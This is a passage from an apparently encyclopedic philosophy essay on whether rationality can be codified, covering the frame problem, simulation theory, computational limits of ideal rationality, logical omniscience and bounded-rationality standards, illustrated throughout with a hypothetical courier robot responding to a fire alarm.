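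The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same is true of physics. A strict law about when a struck match will light would have to mention the oxygen in the room, how damp the match is and many other conditions. If rationality depends on context and on people's varying ends, its principles could mention those too. Child doesn't explain why the list of conditions could never be completed.

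For a finite robot the list would end, because a lookup table like Block's could give the right action for every history its sensors can distinguish. But somebody would have to decide what to write on each line, and a theory of rationality was supposed to help with that. Child's argument is more convincing as a claim about principles short enough for people to learn and apply to new cases. Only principles like these would help an observer in the corridor.

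The principles may also have no fixed order of priority. Davidson mentions the rules of logic, the principles of total evidence and continence, and Quine's principle that we should change as few beliefs as possible when new evidence conflicts with them. A robot that hears the alarm can't fully satisfy all of these. If it gathers all the evidence about whether there is a fire, it may act too late. If it changes as few beliefs as possible, it may assume that this is another drill. Unless something determines which principle comes first, each can specify only what to do other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this as another way to understand uncodifiability. It finds conflicting hints in Davidson, who denied that the principles could be listed exhaustively but sometimes wrote as if they never conflict at an ideal level.

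It may even be reasonable to break a principle of rationality. Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that acting against one's considered judgement is sometimes more rational than following it, because the judgement could be wrong. Marcia Baron argued in 1988 that self-deception is generally wrong but can occasionally make it easier to live with something one can't change. Carlos, who deceived himself about his driving test, might sleep better as a result if it was too late to practise. The principle of total evidence counts against his belief that he will pass, and his interests count in its favour, so an interpreter would need to know which matters more.

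### Relevance and the frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the original frame problem, a difficulty in using logic to describe actions. A programmer can tell a robot that if it opens a door, the door will be open, but it doesn't follow logically that its parcel will still be on board or that the lights will still be on. The programmer has to add a statement for each thing that opening a door leaves unchanged, and do the same for every other action. With 20 actions and 50 facts, this could take almost 1,000 statements. Logicians have since found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless some action changes them.

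Philosophers use the same name for a wider problem, which is how a thinker can tell which of its beliefs bear on what it is doing. Dennett's 1984 essay "Cognitive Wheels" illustrates this with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and it pulls out the wagon holding the battery. The bomb is on the wagon too, and the robot knows this but fails to see that it matters. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and its bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it is still going through thousands of irrelevant ones in order to ignore them.

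The courier robot faces the same problem when it hears the fire alarm. The date is relevant if the building holds drills on the first Monday of the month. The recipient's duties are relevant if she is a fire warden, because she will be on her way to the assembly point. Even the colour of the carpet is relevant if red carpet marks the escape route. Almost any belief can bear on any other if a third belief connects them. A complete theory of rationality would therefore need a general account of relevance, which nobody has.

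Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, uses this problem against the view that we predict each other by applying a theory of how minds work. She grants that people know truisms, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But to predict from theory alone, they would need a theory that shows what particular beliefs will lead to, given a particular desire. Anyone who thinks we have such a theory must hold that the frame problem has a finite solution and that we all learned it as small children without realising. Heal suspects that no human could know such a theory, although she doesn't try to prove it in this paper.

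Her case rests partly on the failure of attempts so far. Language models have not supplied the missing principles, though they can often pick out what matters. A model told about a fire alarm in an office will probably mention drills, lifts and assembly points, even though no programmer gave it a theory of relevance. But we already knew from human brains that a finite system can often do this. The model's ability lies in billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of principles. Even if somebody could, the list would describe what the model treats as relevant, which may differ from what is relevant.

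### What can be codified

In *La rationalité est-elle incodifiable ?*, Engel (2002) thinks that Davidson's use of the principle of charity depends on the thesis that rationality can't be codified, but he rejects the strongest form of that thesis. He argues that principles of rationality don't come from nowhere, and that at least a strong core of psychological rationality must be codifiable.

This is compatible with most of what McDowell, Child and Heal say. The core could include Loar's fifteen constraints on belief and the rule against circular preferences. These rules prohibit certain combinations of attitudes, and we can recognise a prohibited combination without a theory of relevance. But the core doesn't help much with prediction. The observer can infer from it that if the robot believes the recipient has left the building, it won't also believe that she is in 214, but not whether the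 robot will wait, follow the recipient outside or go back to its charger.

Even precisely stated principles can be controversial. In a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor sets out a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The player may take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by how probable it is given that the player performs the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has $11,000, so she should take only the opaque box. The same recommendation holds for any predictor that is right more than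 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. The contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and whatever they are, the player will get $1,000 more by taking both, so she should take both. Each theory is exact, but philosophers still disagree about which is correct. An interpreter who sees somebody take only the opaque box therefore can't say whether the choice was rational without first choosing between the theories.

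McDowell also argued that because nobody can codify rationality, no strict laws can connect physical states with mental ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that principles of rationality concern what an agent ought to do, while laws concern what it will do. People are sometimes irrational and always have limited abilities, so we can't infer what they will do from what they ought to do. The courier robot's program might contain one line that stops the motors whenever the microphone picks up a siren. Anybody who has read that line can predict that the robot will stop when a siren sounds, even if nobody could write down everything it ought to do in a fire. Uncodifiability is instead a problem for an observer who doesn't know the program and hopes to derive the robot's behaviour from a full statement of what is rational.

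### Using one's own reasoning as a model

Heal thinks that people predict each other well without a statement of the principles of rationality because they use their own reasoning as a model. To predict what a colleague will do when the alarm rings, we imagine having her beliefs and desires, reason from them, and expect her to reach the same conclusion. This is known as simulation. Heal compares it to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel to learn how a real aircraft of the same shape would behave.

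This avoids the problem of relevance. If the colleague is a fire warden with a meeting in ten minutes, it will occur to us that she has to check the offices and that the meeting no longer matters. We don't need a theory to see that these facts are important, because we are already good at noticing such things when we make our own decisions.

The philosopher Richard Grandy had proposed a similar approach to interpretation in 1973. According to his principle of humanity, we should choose attributions that make the connections between a person's beliefs, her desires and the world as much like our own as possible. The principle of charity, at least in its stronger form, favours whatever attributions make her right. The two principles support different attributions when a mistake is natural. In one of Grandy's examples, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher.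 Paul can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who isn't a philosopher. The only man who actually has a martini is a philosopher, but Paul can't see him. Paul would be right if we took him to mean the hidden man, but it makes much more sense to say that he is wrong about the man in front of him. Similarly, if somebody has swapped two nameplates and the robot stops at 215 with a parcel for 214, we should say that it has been misled, as we would have been.

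Simulation doesn't obviously differ from using a theory. Heal imagines a person who can unhook her own heart, feed it the signals it would get after three flights of stairs, and observe how fast it beats. This person could use her heart to predict other people's heart rates. Its size and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a whole group of her predictions, just as a statement in a theory of hearts would. Heal takes a definition from the philosopher Martin Davies, on which somebody tacitly knows a theory if separate elements inside her play the roles of its separate statements. The person with the heart would meet this definition. By the same argument, anybody who predicts others by running her own mind in this way would have a tacit theory of minds.

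Heal avoids this result by making a claim only about people's abilities, leaving open what mechanism lies behind them. She says that the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. She compares this to thinking about possibilities. When we wonder what would happen if the lift broke down, we use the same understanding of lifts as when we believe it has broken down. It makes no sense to suppose that we have one theory of actual lifts and another of possible lifts. Likewise, we can work out what a colleague will conclude about the lift only by thinking about the lift ourselves. Heal later called this co-cognition.

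### Lottery tickets and coffee mugs

In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols (1997) object that "simulation" covers very different things. If we want to know what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, we can do the sum ourselves. They call this actual-situation simulation and agree that people do it all the time. To simulate Martha's reaction to the news that her house has burned down, we would have to put imaginary beliefs and desires through our own decision-making and treat the result as a prediction instead of acting on it. They think it is far less clear that people do this.

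Stich and Nichols argued that the second kind of simulation makes a testable prediction. A person who uses a theory of minds will go wrong where the theory has gaps. Someone who instead imagines the right situation and runs her own mind on it should get the right answer, even when she has no idea why people behave that way. So they looked for cases where people's behavior surprises almost everybody.

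In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted more money for it than people who had been handed one. In a later study, subjects watched one of two videotapes of a man setting a price for a ticket. The tapes were identical except that he chose the ticket in one and the experimenter handed it to him in the other. Subjects who saw him choose the ticket did not predict a higher price than those who saw him receive it. This evidence is shaky, because Kühberger and colleagues questioned in 1995 whether Langer's original result can be replicated. Heal, Stich and Nichols assumed for the sake of argument that the result was genuine.

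A study of mugs gives better evidence. People often demand more money to part with something they own than they would otherwise think it was worth, which psychologists call the endowment effect. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let subjects examine an engraved mug, then asked them to imagine owning it and say what they would sell it for. Shortly afterwards they gave the subjects a mug just like it and offered to buy it back. The subjects asked for systematically more than they had predicted. They had been predicting their own behavior only minutes ahead, with the mug in front of them, so it is hard to think of better conditions for simulation.

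Heal points out that other beliefs and emotions can interfere with a simulation. Somebody might run it correctly and then ignore the answer because a friend told her to expect something else. A person in a rage might reason differently from the calm person she is trying to predict. But Heal doubts that such interference explains the errors about tickets and mugs. She proposes instead that simulation works only where one thought leads to another rationally, or at least intelligibly. Owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so we shouldn't expect to predict the extra attachment by thinking about the mug.

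Stich and Nichols reply that Heal's notion of rationality can be adjusted to fit the results. Heal allows that people take short cuts and reason under pressure, so she doesn't mean the standards of logic and decision theory, but she gives no other test. Stich and Nichols cite a case from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which two men share a car to the airport and arrive 30 minutes late for their flights. Mr Crane's flight left on time, while Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. When asked who would be more upset, 96% of subjects said Mr Tees. They are probably right, although nobody has checked. But Mr Tees has no better reason to be upset than Mr Crane. The only apparent reason to call his reaction more rational than wanting extra money for a mug is that people can predict it.

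Another of their comparisons concerns a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stich and Nichols found, though only in informal experiments, that observers are good at predicting this mistake. People given false evidence that they are good at spotting fake suicide notes still believe they are good at it after learning that the evidence was false, but observers don't predict this. Both are errors of reasoning, so Heal would have to explain why only the second is too irrational to simulate.

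This criticism is damaging because simulation was supposed to spare the interpreter from having to say what rationality is. If she can trust a simulation only where people are rational, she needs a theory of rationality after all to know where that is. Stich and Nichols suggest dropping the restriction and saying only that some mental processes can run on imaginary beliefs and desires and others can't. Researchers would have to find out which by experiment. Stich and Nichols suggest studying people whose brain damage affects their own decisions, since these people should also predict others badly if they do it by simulation. Dropping the restriction makes the theory more modest and easier to test, but an interpreter can no longer tell in advance when to rely on it.

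### Whether we have to think the thoughts we predict

In her later work on co-cognition, Heal claims that thinking about other people's thoughts requires us, "in usual and central cases", to think about the same subject matter. She regards this as an a priori truth that doesn't depend on experiments. Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, reply that the claim is either false or too obvious to be worth disputing.

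They imagine that Pam belongs to an exotic New Age religion, and that Jack, an atheist, knows nothing about it. Jack hears that Pam believes that a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", and that Sam's "kong" has been "debinating" him from it. He has no idea whether she also believes that Sam will lose his Clear. He then learns four more of her beliefs. One is that a hostile bekong always succeeds against a person who isn't being debinated, and the other three imply that Sam's kong can no longer debinate him. Learning these beliefs is enough for Jack to infer that Pam believes Sam will lose his Clear, although he can't think any of these thoughts himself.

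In this version Jack still shares Pam's understanding of words such as "unless". Nichols and Stich therefore add a believer called Cam, whose logical words Jack doesn't understand either. If Jack learns that Cam's sect regularly moves from sentences of one form to sentences of another, he can still predict which sentence Cam will accept next. Nichols and Stich conclude that co-cognition isn't strictly necessary. If Heal means only that we usually rely on it and would be lost without it, they agree, and they doubt that anybody has ever denied it.

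Their examples refute the claim that co-cognition is always necessary, but they don't solve the problem of relevance. Jack succeeds because somebody has already picked out the four beliefs he needs. Pam must have thousands of others, about karma, buses and her rent, and if Jack had to search them all, he wouldn't know which were relevant. Pam's fellow believers would know at once, because they think about these matters too. Heal can therefore say that co-cognition matters most when nobody has already selected the evidence, as in most of ordinary life.

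### Predicting a machine that reasons differently

Heal explains the success of co-cognition by saying that people are rational in a minimal sense, because connections in their thought tend to follow connections between things. Nichols and Stich answer that the explanation doesn't require such rationality. Two people could share a completely false religion and still predict each other's religious beliefs very well. Simulation works if the interpreter and the other person start from similar beliefs and reason in similar ways, even if both are wrong.

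People can usually assume this likeness in each other. Stich and Nichols suggest that when we don't know whether somebody believes something, we may assume that she believes what we do. If we know who runs the university, we would guess that a colleague does too. This is a poor assumption about a courier robot. When the alarm rings and the fire doors close, somebody who imagines being in the corridor thinks of smoke and the nearest exit. A robot with only a map and a route planner detects that its route is blocked and looks for another, perhaps towards the fire. The observer could try to imagine having no concept of fire, but she would also have to imagine not knowing why alarms ring or why people run. To decide which of her beliefs to set aside, she needs to know how the robot works.

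Grandy's principle can help when the robot has different evidence from ours. A robot that keeps driving into glass doors seems senseless until we learn that its laser passes through glass. With only its readings, we would have driven into the door too. It is much harder to make this allowance when the robot has the same evidence as us but reasons from it differently.

The difficulty is smallest for simple machines. An engineer can predict a route planner that uses only distance and battery charge from its program, because the planner never has to work out what else is relevant. We could predict a machine that had human concerns and reasoned as people do about as easily as we predict a colleague, by asking what we would do in its place. The hardest machine to predict would be one that takes in as much as a person does but connects it differently, because we could neither list its principles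 nor rely on our own reasoning. Language-model agents may come close to this. They learned from human writing and their reasoning often reads like ours, but small changes in wording that a person would ignore can alter what they seem to believe, so we can't always predict them by imagining ourselves in their place.

An engineer can test a copy of the robot, which nobody can do with a person. She can load its program into a second robot, put that robot in a similar corridor and sound the alarm. This is actual-situation simulation with a nearly perfect model, and it works even if the robot is irrational, provided that the test resembles the real situation in every way that affects the robot. To check that, she has to know what the robot treats as relevant. If the copy backs into an alcove, she can expect the original to do the same, but she still has to work out whether it wants to clear the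 way for people or only to get away from the noise.

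## The computational cost of ideal rationality

Even if philosophers settled their disputes and wrote down a complete theory of rationality, it could be impractical to use for three reasons. Stating the theory takes time and space, depending on the number and length of its principles. Following it takes an agent time and memory, because the agent has to work out what the principles require in its situation. Applying it to another agent takes an interpreter effort, because she has to work out what the principles require of that agent while also finding out what it believes and wants.

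A theory's length doesn't determine how much computation it takes to apply. A lookup table like Block's would be easy to follow but too long for anyone to write out. The rules of chess fit on a page, and so does the principle that a player should choose a move that guarantees the best result she can force, but in most positions nobody can work out which move that is.

An interpreter sometimes has less to do than the agent. If the courier robot has found a route past forty offices that is under 600 metres long, she can confirm this by adding up the distances, which is much easier than finding the route. But she also has to choose what to attribute to the robot. If there are forty things it may or may not believe, it could have any of 2^40 sets of beliefs, or about a trillion. If she took the principle of charity to require perfect consistency, she would have to rule out every inconsistent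 set.

### Checking beliefs with a truth table

Consistency is one of the more modest requirements of rationality. An agent's beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. Suppose the robot believes that Ana or Ben is in, that the lights are on if Ana is in, that the lights are off, and that Ben is out. These beliefs combine three simple propositions: Ana is in, Ben is in, and the lights are on. A truth table for three propositions has eight rows, one for each combination of truth and falsity. No row makes all four beliefs true, so the robot's beliefs are inconsistent.

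Each new simple proposition doubles the number of rows in a truth table. Ten propositions need 1,024 rows, and *n* propositions need 2^n. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, an estimate at the time of the age of the universe. He concluded that it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent propositions.

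His arithmetic is correct. If a proton is 10^-15 metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10^-24 seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds, so the computer could check about 1.9 × 10^41 rows. That is enough to finish a table for 137 propositions, which has 1.7 × 10^41 rows, but not one for 138, which has 3.5 × 10^41. With more recent estimates of the proton's diameter (about 1.7 × 10^-15 metres) and the universe's age (13.8 billion years), the limit falls to 135 propositions. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more propositions. One that checked a million rows a second would need about 40 million billion years for 100 propositions.

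If the robot had 138 beliefs, each about a different person being in, it wouldn't need a truth table to check that they were consistent, because logically independent propositions can all be true together. The calculation matters for beliefs that combine simple propositions with words such as "or", "not" and "if". It also assumes that the agent uses a truth table, and there are often better methods.

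### Problems that are hard for every method

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that checking beliefs for consistency is the same task as satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem efficiently. If they are right, a better algorithm alone can't make ideal rationality feasible.

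Roughly, computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked fast. Consistency is in NP. If somebody gives the robot a combination of truth values that makes all its beliefs true, it can confirm this by going through the beliefs one at a time, but finding such a combination is hard. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it fast. Consistency is NP-complete, so a fast method for checking it would also give us fast methods for thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and route planning. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts think none exists, but this is unproven.

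Ordinary reasoning also uses words such as "every" and "some", which first-order logic adds to "and", "or" and "not". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows from some premises in first-order logic. A computer that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find one if the conclusion follows, but it may search forever if the conclusion doesn't. This limit applies however much time the agent has. It doesn't affect a robot that only reasons about forty known offices, because "every office is locked" then means the same as forty statements about particular offices. But the robot still has to check a great many simple propositions for consistency.

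An agent that reasons with probabilities has similar trouble. Suppose it keeps track of thirty yes-or-no facts about a building. Listing the probability of every combination would take about a billion entries. A Bayesian network is much shorter because it gives each fact's probabilities in terms of only the few others it directly depends on. If each depends on at most three, 240 numbers are enough. This makes the agent's beliefs much easier to state but not always easier to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

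Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability given evidence is also NP-hard, for any fixed margin of error below 0.5. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of twenty simple propositions is true. An alarm sounds if the results make all of the robot's beliefs true, and it also sounds by accident once in a trillion times. If the alarm sounds and the beliefs are inconsistent, the probability that they all came out true is 0. If they are consistent, at least one of the roughly million combinations makes them all true, which is so much likelier than an accident that the probability is above 0.99999. We could still tell from an estimate that is off by as much as 0.4 whether the beliefs are consistent, so a fast method for making rough estimates would also be a fast method for checking consistency.

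The ideal may also require the agent to learn from evidence as well as possible. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, then combines the programs' predictions according to their weights. This method can be described in a few lines, but no computer can carry it out. To find out which programs would produce the data, the predictor would have to determine which of them will run forever without producing anything more. Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another will stop. If one could, somebody could use it to write a program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

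A real machine can approximate Solomonoff's predictor by running more programs for longer, but no general method can determine how close the approximation is. An observer looking for the simplest description of an agent by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure has the same problem, because she can't in general compute the length of the shortest program.

### Logical omniscience

These results matter for attribution because an observer who assumes ideal rationality will credit an agent with the answers to problems it can't solve.

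In chess, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The rules determine which is true, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rules would know the result of perfect play. Nobody knows it, because there are roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need more than a billion times the age of the universe. Dennett's chess player can still predict a computer's moves by looking for good ones. But if White can in fact force a win and the player takes ideal rationality literally, she would have to say that a program playing Black knows before the first move that it is lost against a perfect opponent. An actual program plays the opening as it would if the game were not lost.

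This problem, called logical omniscience, arises from a natural way to describe belief, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962. On this view, to believe something is to rule out the possibilities in which it is false. If the robot believes that Ana is in 214 and that 214 is on the second floor, it has ruled out every possibility in which either is false, and therefore every possibility in which Ana isn't on the second floor. By the same reasoning, it believes every consequence of its beliefs, however hard that consequence is to find. Parikh (2007) points out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* that anyone who knew the Peano axioms, a standard set of assumptions about whole numbers, would know every theorem that follows from them. It is then hard to see how anyone could learn something from a proof.

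An agent's apparent knowledge can also depend on how we ask. Stalnaker gives the example of somebody who can easily confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but can't readily name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answers contain the same information. Similarly, the robot could confirm the length of a 590-metre route past all forty offices if we showed it the route, but it might never have found that route by itself. We can't predict how it will behave until we know whether it has to check a route or find one.

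### Why the ideal is hard to revise downwards

In *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Jago (2006) accepts Dennett's general approach but argues that the intentional stance attributes too many beliefs to agents with limited resources. He imagines a chess player who could win with a certain series of moves but loses because he has too little time to look that far ahead. The player knows the rules and can see the board, so by Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs we would credit him with knowing the winning moves and predict that he will make them.

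Dennett replied to Stich's example of the boy who gives the wrong change by arguing that a slip has no rational explanation, so we shouldn't look for one. Jago thinks this may be right about slips but not about the chess player, who had reasons for his move but couldn't see far enough ahead. A logic exam raises the same difficulty. A student who wants to give true answers and knows the basic rules should get full marks if she believes everything that follows from them, but few students get full marks. Jago proposes that we shouldn't ascribe to agents beliefs they couldn't assent to, given their cognitive limitations.

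Dennett advised revising the assumption of perfect rationality downwards when necessary. Jago complains that nobody has said how to do this, and he considers several ways it might be done.

Hintikka suggested measuring an agent's logical competence by how many nested quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") it can handle. "Every floor has some office that every courier avoids" has three. Jago explains the idea with an urn. Each quantifier is like drawing an object from the urn, and in ordinary logic the contents never change. If they change after, say, the second draw, we get a contradictory description of the world, but an agent who can think only two draws ahead won't notice the contradiction. This agent can therefore fail to believe some logical truths. But the method doesn't limit the agent's reasoning about sentences without quantifiers, so it would still notice every contradiction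 in Cherniak's truth tables. The method also gives the agent the same competence in every subject, whereas a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may understand its difficult consequences and miss easier ones elsewhere.

Another suggestion is to credit the agent with all the consequences of its beliefs and then filter out the ones it isn't aware of. Jago replies that once we can say which sentences pass the filter, we could say what the agent believes without using the ideal. We could also remove the beliefs that are furthest from direct observation, measured by the number of steps needed to justify them. But an agent might have reached the same beliefs by different routes, and we often can't tell which it took, so we don't know how many steps to count.

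### Building up from observations

Jago therefore works in the opposite direction. The observer starts with what the agent has observed and the rules of inference it probably uses, then works out what it could conclude in one step, two steps, and so on. The observer finds the smallest number of steps that explains the agent's behaviour and attributes to the agent everything else it could conclude in that many steps. Jago calls this a fan model because the possible chains of reasoning spread out from the observations.

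Suppose the robot detects that the light in room 214 is off, and its memory contains two rules: if the light is off, nobody is in, and if nobody is in, the parcel should go to reception. If the robot turns round and heads for reception, we can explain this by supposing that it took two steps of inference. We would then credit it with other conclusions it could reach in two steps, but not with knowing the shortest route past forty offices. Similarly, if a chess novice makes a bad move because she can't see its consequences, we can say she believed it was a good one.

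The choice of rules affects how many steps an inference takes. Most people find it easier to go from "if the light is off, nobody is in" and "the light is off" to "nobody is in" than to go from the same rule and "somebody is in" to "the light isn't off". Jago can represent this by including a rule for the easier inference and leaving the agent to derive the harder one, which takes seven steps in a standard system. If the agent is a program with known rules, the observer can use those. For a fixed set of rules, a finite procedure can always determine whether the agent has a given belief in the model, but it may be slow. If ten inferences are possible at every step, there are 100 chains of two steps and 10^20 chains of twenty.

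Kaplan and Schubert (2000) give a useful test for any remedy of this kind. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, but many logics that remove logical omniscience lose this inference too. A fan model passes the test as long as the premises are observations and the model allows at least one step. But the step limit can produce odd results. Suppose the limit is two steps and the robot needs both to conclude that nobody is in. In the model, the robot then believes that nobody is in and that the parcel should go to reception if nobody is in, but it doesn't believe that the parcel should go to reception. Jago compares this to drawing a line between red and orange on a colour chart. Any exact limit is artificial, but we may still need one.

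The comparison is fair, and the model shows that we can attribute beliefs without starting from an ideal. It works less well for predicting an unfamiliar agent. An observer who doesn't know how the robot reasons has to guess its rules, and if she does know, she is already relying partly on the design stance. The depth she infers from one task may also be wrong for another. Jago deals with this by excluding inferences that are irrelevant to the task, using a network that records how closely any two sentences are related. Somebody has to supply that network, which brings back the frame problem.

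### Whether the hard cases come up

A defender of the ideal can reply that hardness results concern the worst cases. If a problem is NP-complete, no method is likely to be fast on *every* instance as instances get larger, but most instances an agent meets might still be easy.

This is a good answer to Cherniak's calculation. Suppose the robot's 138 simple propositions fall into 23 groups of six, one for each office, and no belief connects different offices. The robot can check each group separately with 64 rows, for a total of 1,472 rows instead of 3.5 × 10^41. Beliefs of the form "if this and this, then that" are also easy to check, however many there are. Programs that verify computer chip designs regularly handle consistency problems with many thousands of simple propositions. Bayesian networks can be easy to compute with too, for example when the connections between facts form a tree.

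But some hard cases look ordinary. Suppose the robot believes that each of eleven parcels is in one of ten lockers and that no two parcels share a locker. A person can easily see that this is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Armin Haken's 1985 proof that to show this, resolution, a method many automated theorem provers use, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of lockers. Samuel Buss later showed that other standard methods have much shorter proofs. Whether a case is hard can therefore depend on how the agent reasons, and an observer who sees the contradiction at once may wrongly assume that the robot sees it too.

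The defence also depends on beliefs falling into small groups, and because of the frame problem the agent may not know in advance which beliefs it can safely consider separately. The defence doesn't help with chess, where most positions are too hard for anyone to solve, or make Solomonoff's predictor computable. It shows that a finite agent can often meet some of the requirements of ideal rationality, but an ideally rational agent must always meet all of them.

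### Idealisation in physics and in psychology

The other defence is that every science idealises. Physicists calculate with frictionless surfaces and gases whose molecules take up no space, and nobody objects that neither exists. Perhaps the perfectly rational agent is the same sort of useful fiction. Cherniak (1983) considers a related objection, that human forgetfulness and carelessness are matters for teachers and engineers, not philosophers. He answers that how human memory is organised does bear on basic philosophical questions once we stop assuming an ideal agent.

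Physicists can usually estimate how wrong an idealisation is. If we ignore the air, a parcel dropped from a height of one metre takes 0.45 seconds to reach the floor. A physicist can estimate how much the air slows it down and correct the answer. The less air there is, the more accurate the simple answer is. Ideal rationality has no general correction like this. A chess program with twice the computing power may play better, but it isn't measurably closer to working out who wins with perfect play. Computers have solved some endgames completely and found positions in which one side can force a win, but only after more than 500 moves. An observer who knew this and assumed ideal rationality would confidently predict a win, but an ordinary program might well make no progress from such a position.

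The comparison does work for some purposes. No heat engine can beat a certain theoretical efficiency, and this limit is useful to engineers even though no real engine reaches it. Similarly, if no route would get the robot to its charger before the battery runs out, we can be sure that it won't get there, however well it reasons. The ideal also works when the best choice is easy to find, as it is for Dennett's mouse, because the agent's limits then don't affect the answer.

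The ideal can also serve as a standard for criticism. Jago uses it to describe an agent's commitments, meaning what follows from its judgements. If someone accepts an argument's premises but rejects a conclusion that follows from them, we can show her that she has made a mistake, even if we would never have said that she already believed the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply to the problem of logical omniscience, which is that the usual logics of knowledge describe what an agent could know in principle. This reply makes sense of the logic, but an agent acts on what it has worked out. The robot will take a 700-metre route if that is the best it has found, even if its map implies that a 590-metre route exists.

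## Weaker standards of rationality that a finite agent can meet

The courier robot can't meet the ideal standard of rationality, but an observer who drops every standard can't infer its behaviour from its beliefs and goals. She needs a weaker standard that someone can state, that a real machine can meet, and that rules out most of the beliefs and goals the robot might have.

The observer could keep the ideal and grade agents by how close they come to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of a reflective adult who seems more rational than a young child because she checks more of her beliefs for consistency. Grades help the observer compare agents but not predict their behavior. If she learns that the robot checks a tenth of its beliefs, she still doesn't know which tenth.

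### Minimal rationality

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, an article with the same title as his later book, calls an action apparently appropriate if it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires according to the agent's own beliefs. An ideal agent would take every such action. Cherniak thinks an agent needs much less than this to have beliefs and desires:

- It attempts some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions.
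- It makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that seem useful for choosing actions.
- It eliminates some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs.

He adds that the agent mustn't attempt too many inappropriate actions. Otherwise a robot that moved at random would count as wanting almost anything, because it would eventually do something that suited any goal we named.

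Cherniak imagines a person who lives below a dam. She supposedly believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining, but she would never conclude that the dam will break, even to save her life. If she made no useful inferences of this kind, she could act on her beliefs only by luck, and Cherniak would say that she didn't have them.

His main argument is by elimination. If we required no rationality at all, we couldn't predict what somebody will do from her beliefs, and if we required perfect rationality, nobody would have beliefs. But we do predict people from their beliefs, so we must be using a standard somewhere in between. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show where in between the standard lies. The word "some" in his conditions is so weak that a robot that wants to deliver its parcel could satisfy all three and still roll past this particular door.

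Dennett had raised this problem in 1971, when he asked what would "guide our choice" of a standard below perfection. Cherniak answers that the particular agent's psychology does. Most people easily get from "if it's a holiday, the office is closed" to "if the office isn't closed, it isn't a holiday". They find it harder to see that if there is somebody whose presence would mean every office is open, then every office is open if everybody is in. People are also much more likely to combine two beliefs when they have both in mind. If a tenant is thinking that her landlord gets angry when she plays the trumpet, and that she is playing it now, she will almost certainly conclude that he will be angry, but she may not if she learned the two facts months apart.

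The conditions remain vague even with these details, but Cherniak points out that vague predictions can be enough. For example, we can warn a guest not to sit on an antique chair without knowing how much weight it will bear.

This reply works well for people, because we all know roughly what other people find easy. We don't know this about an unfamiliar robot, and what we know about people may mislead us. A person sees at once that eleven parcels can't go into ten lockers unless some share, but a program that relies on resolution may never reach that conclusion. Cherniak's standard is easy to state and meet, but to get predictions from it, the observer has to add a theory of how the robot reasons.

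Cherniak also describes a higher standard, pragmatic rationality, which requires an agent to make all the feasible inferences that seem useful and no others. He doesn't make it a condition of having beliefs, because people often fall short of it. But it does take into account that thinking uses time and effort, so someone who spent the day deriving sound but pointless conclusions would be behaving irrationally.

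### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) starts from the fact that deliberation takes time. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which is impossible for an agent that must first work out what that action is. An agent with what the paper calls calculative rationality eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. A third kind of agent would choose the best combination of thinking and acting, but working out which computations are worth doing is often harder than the original problem.

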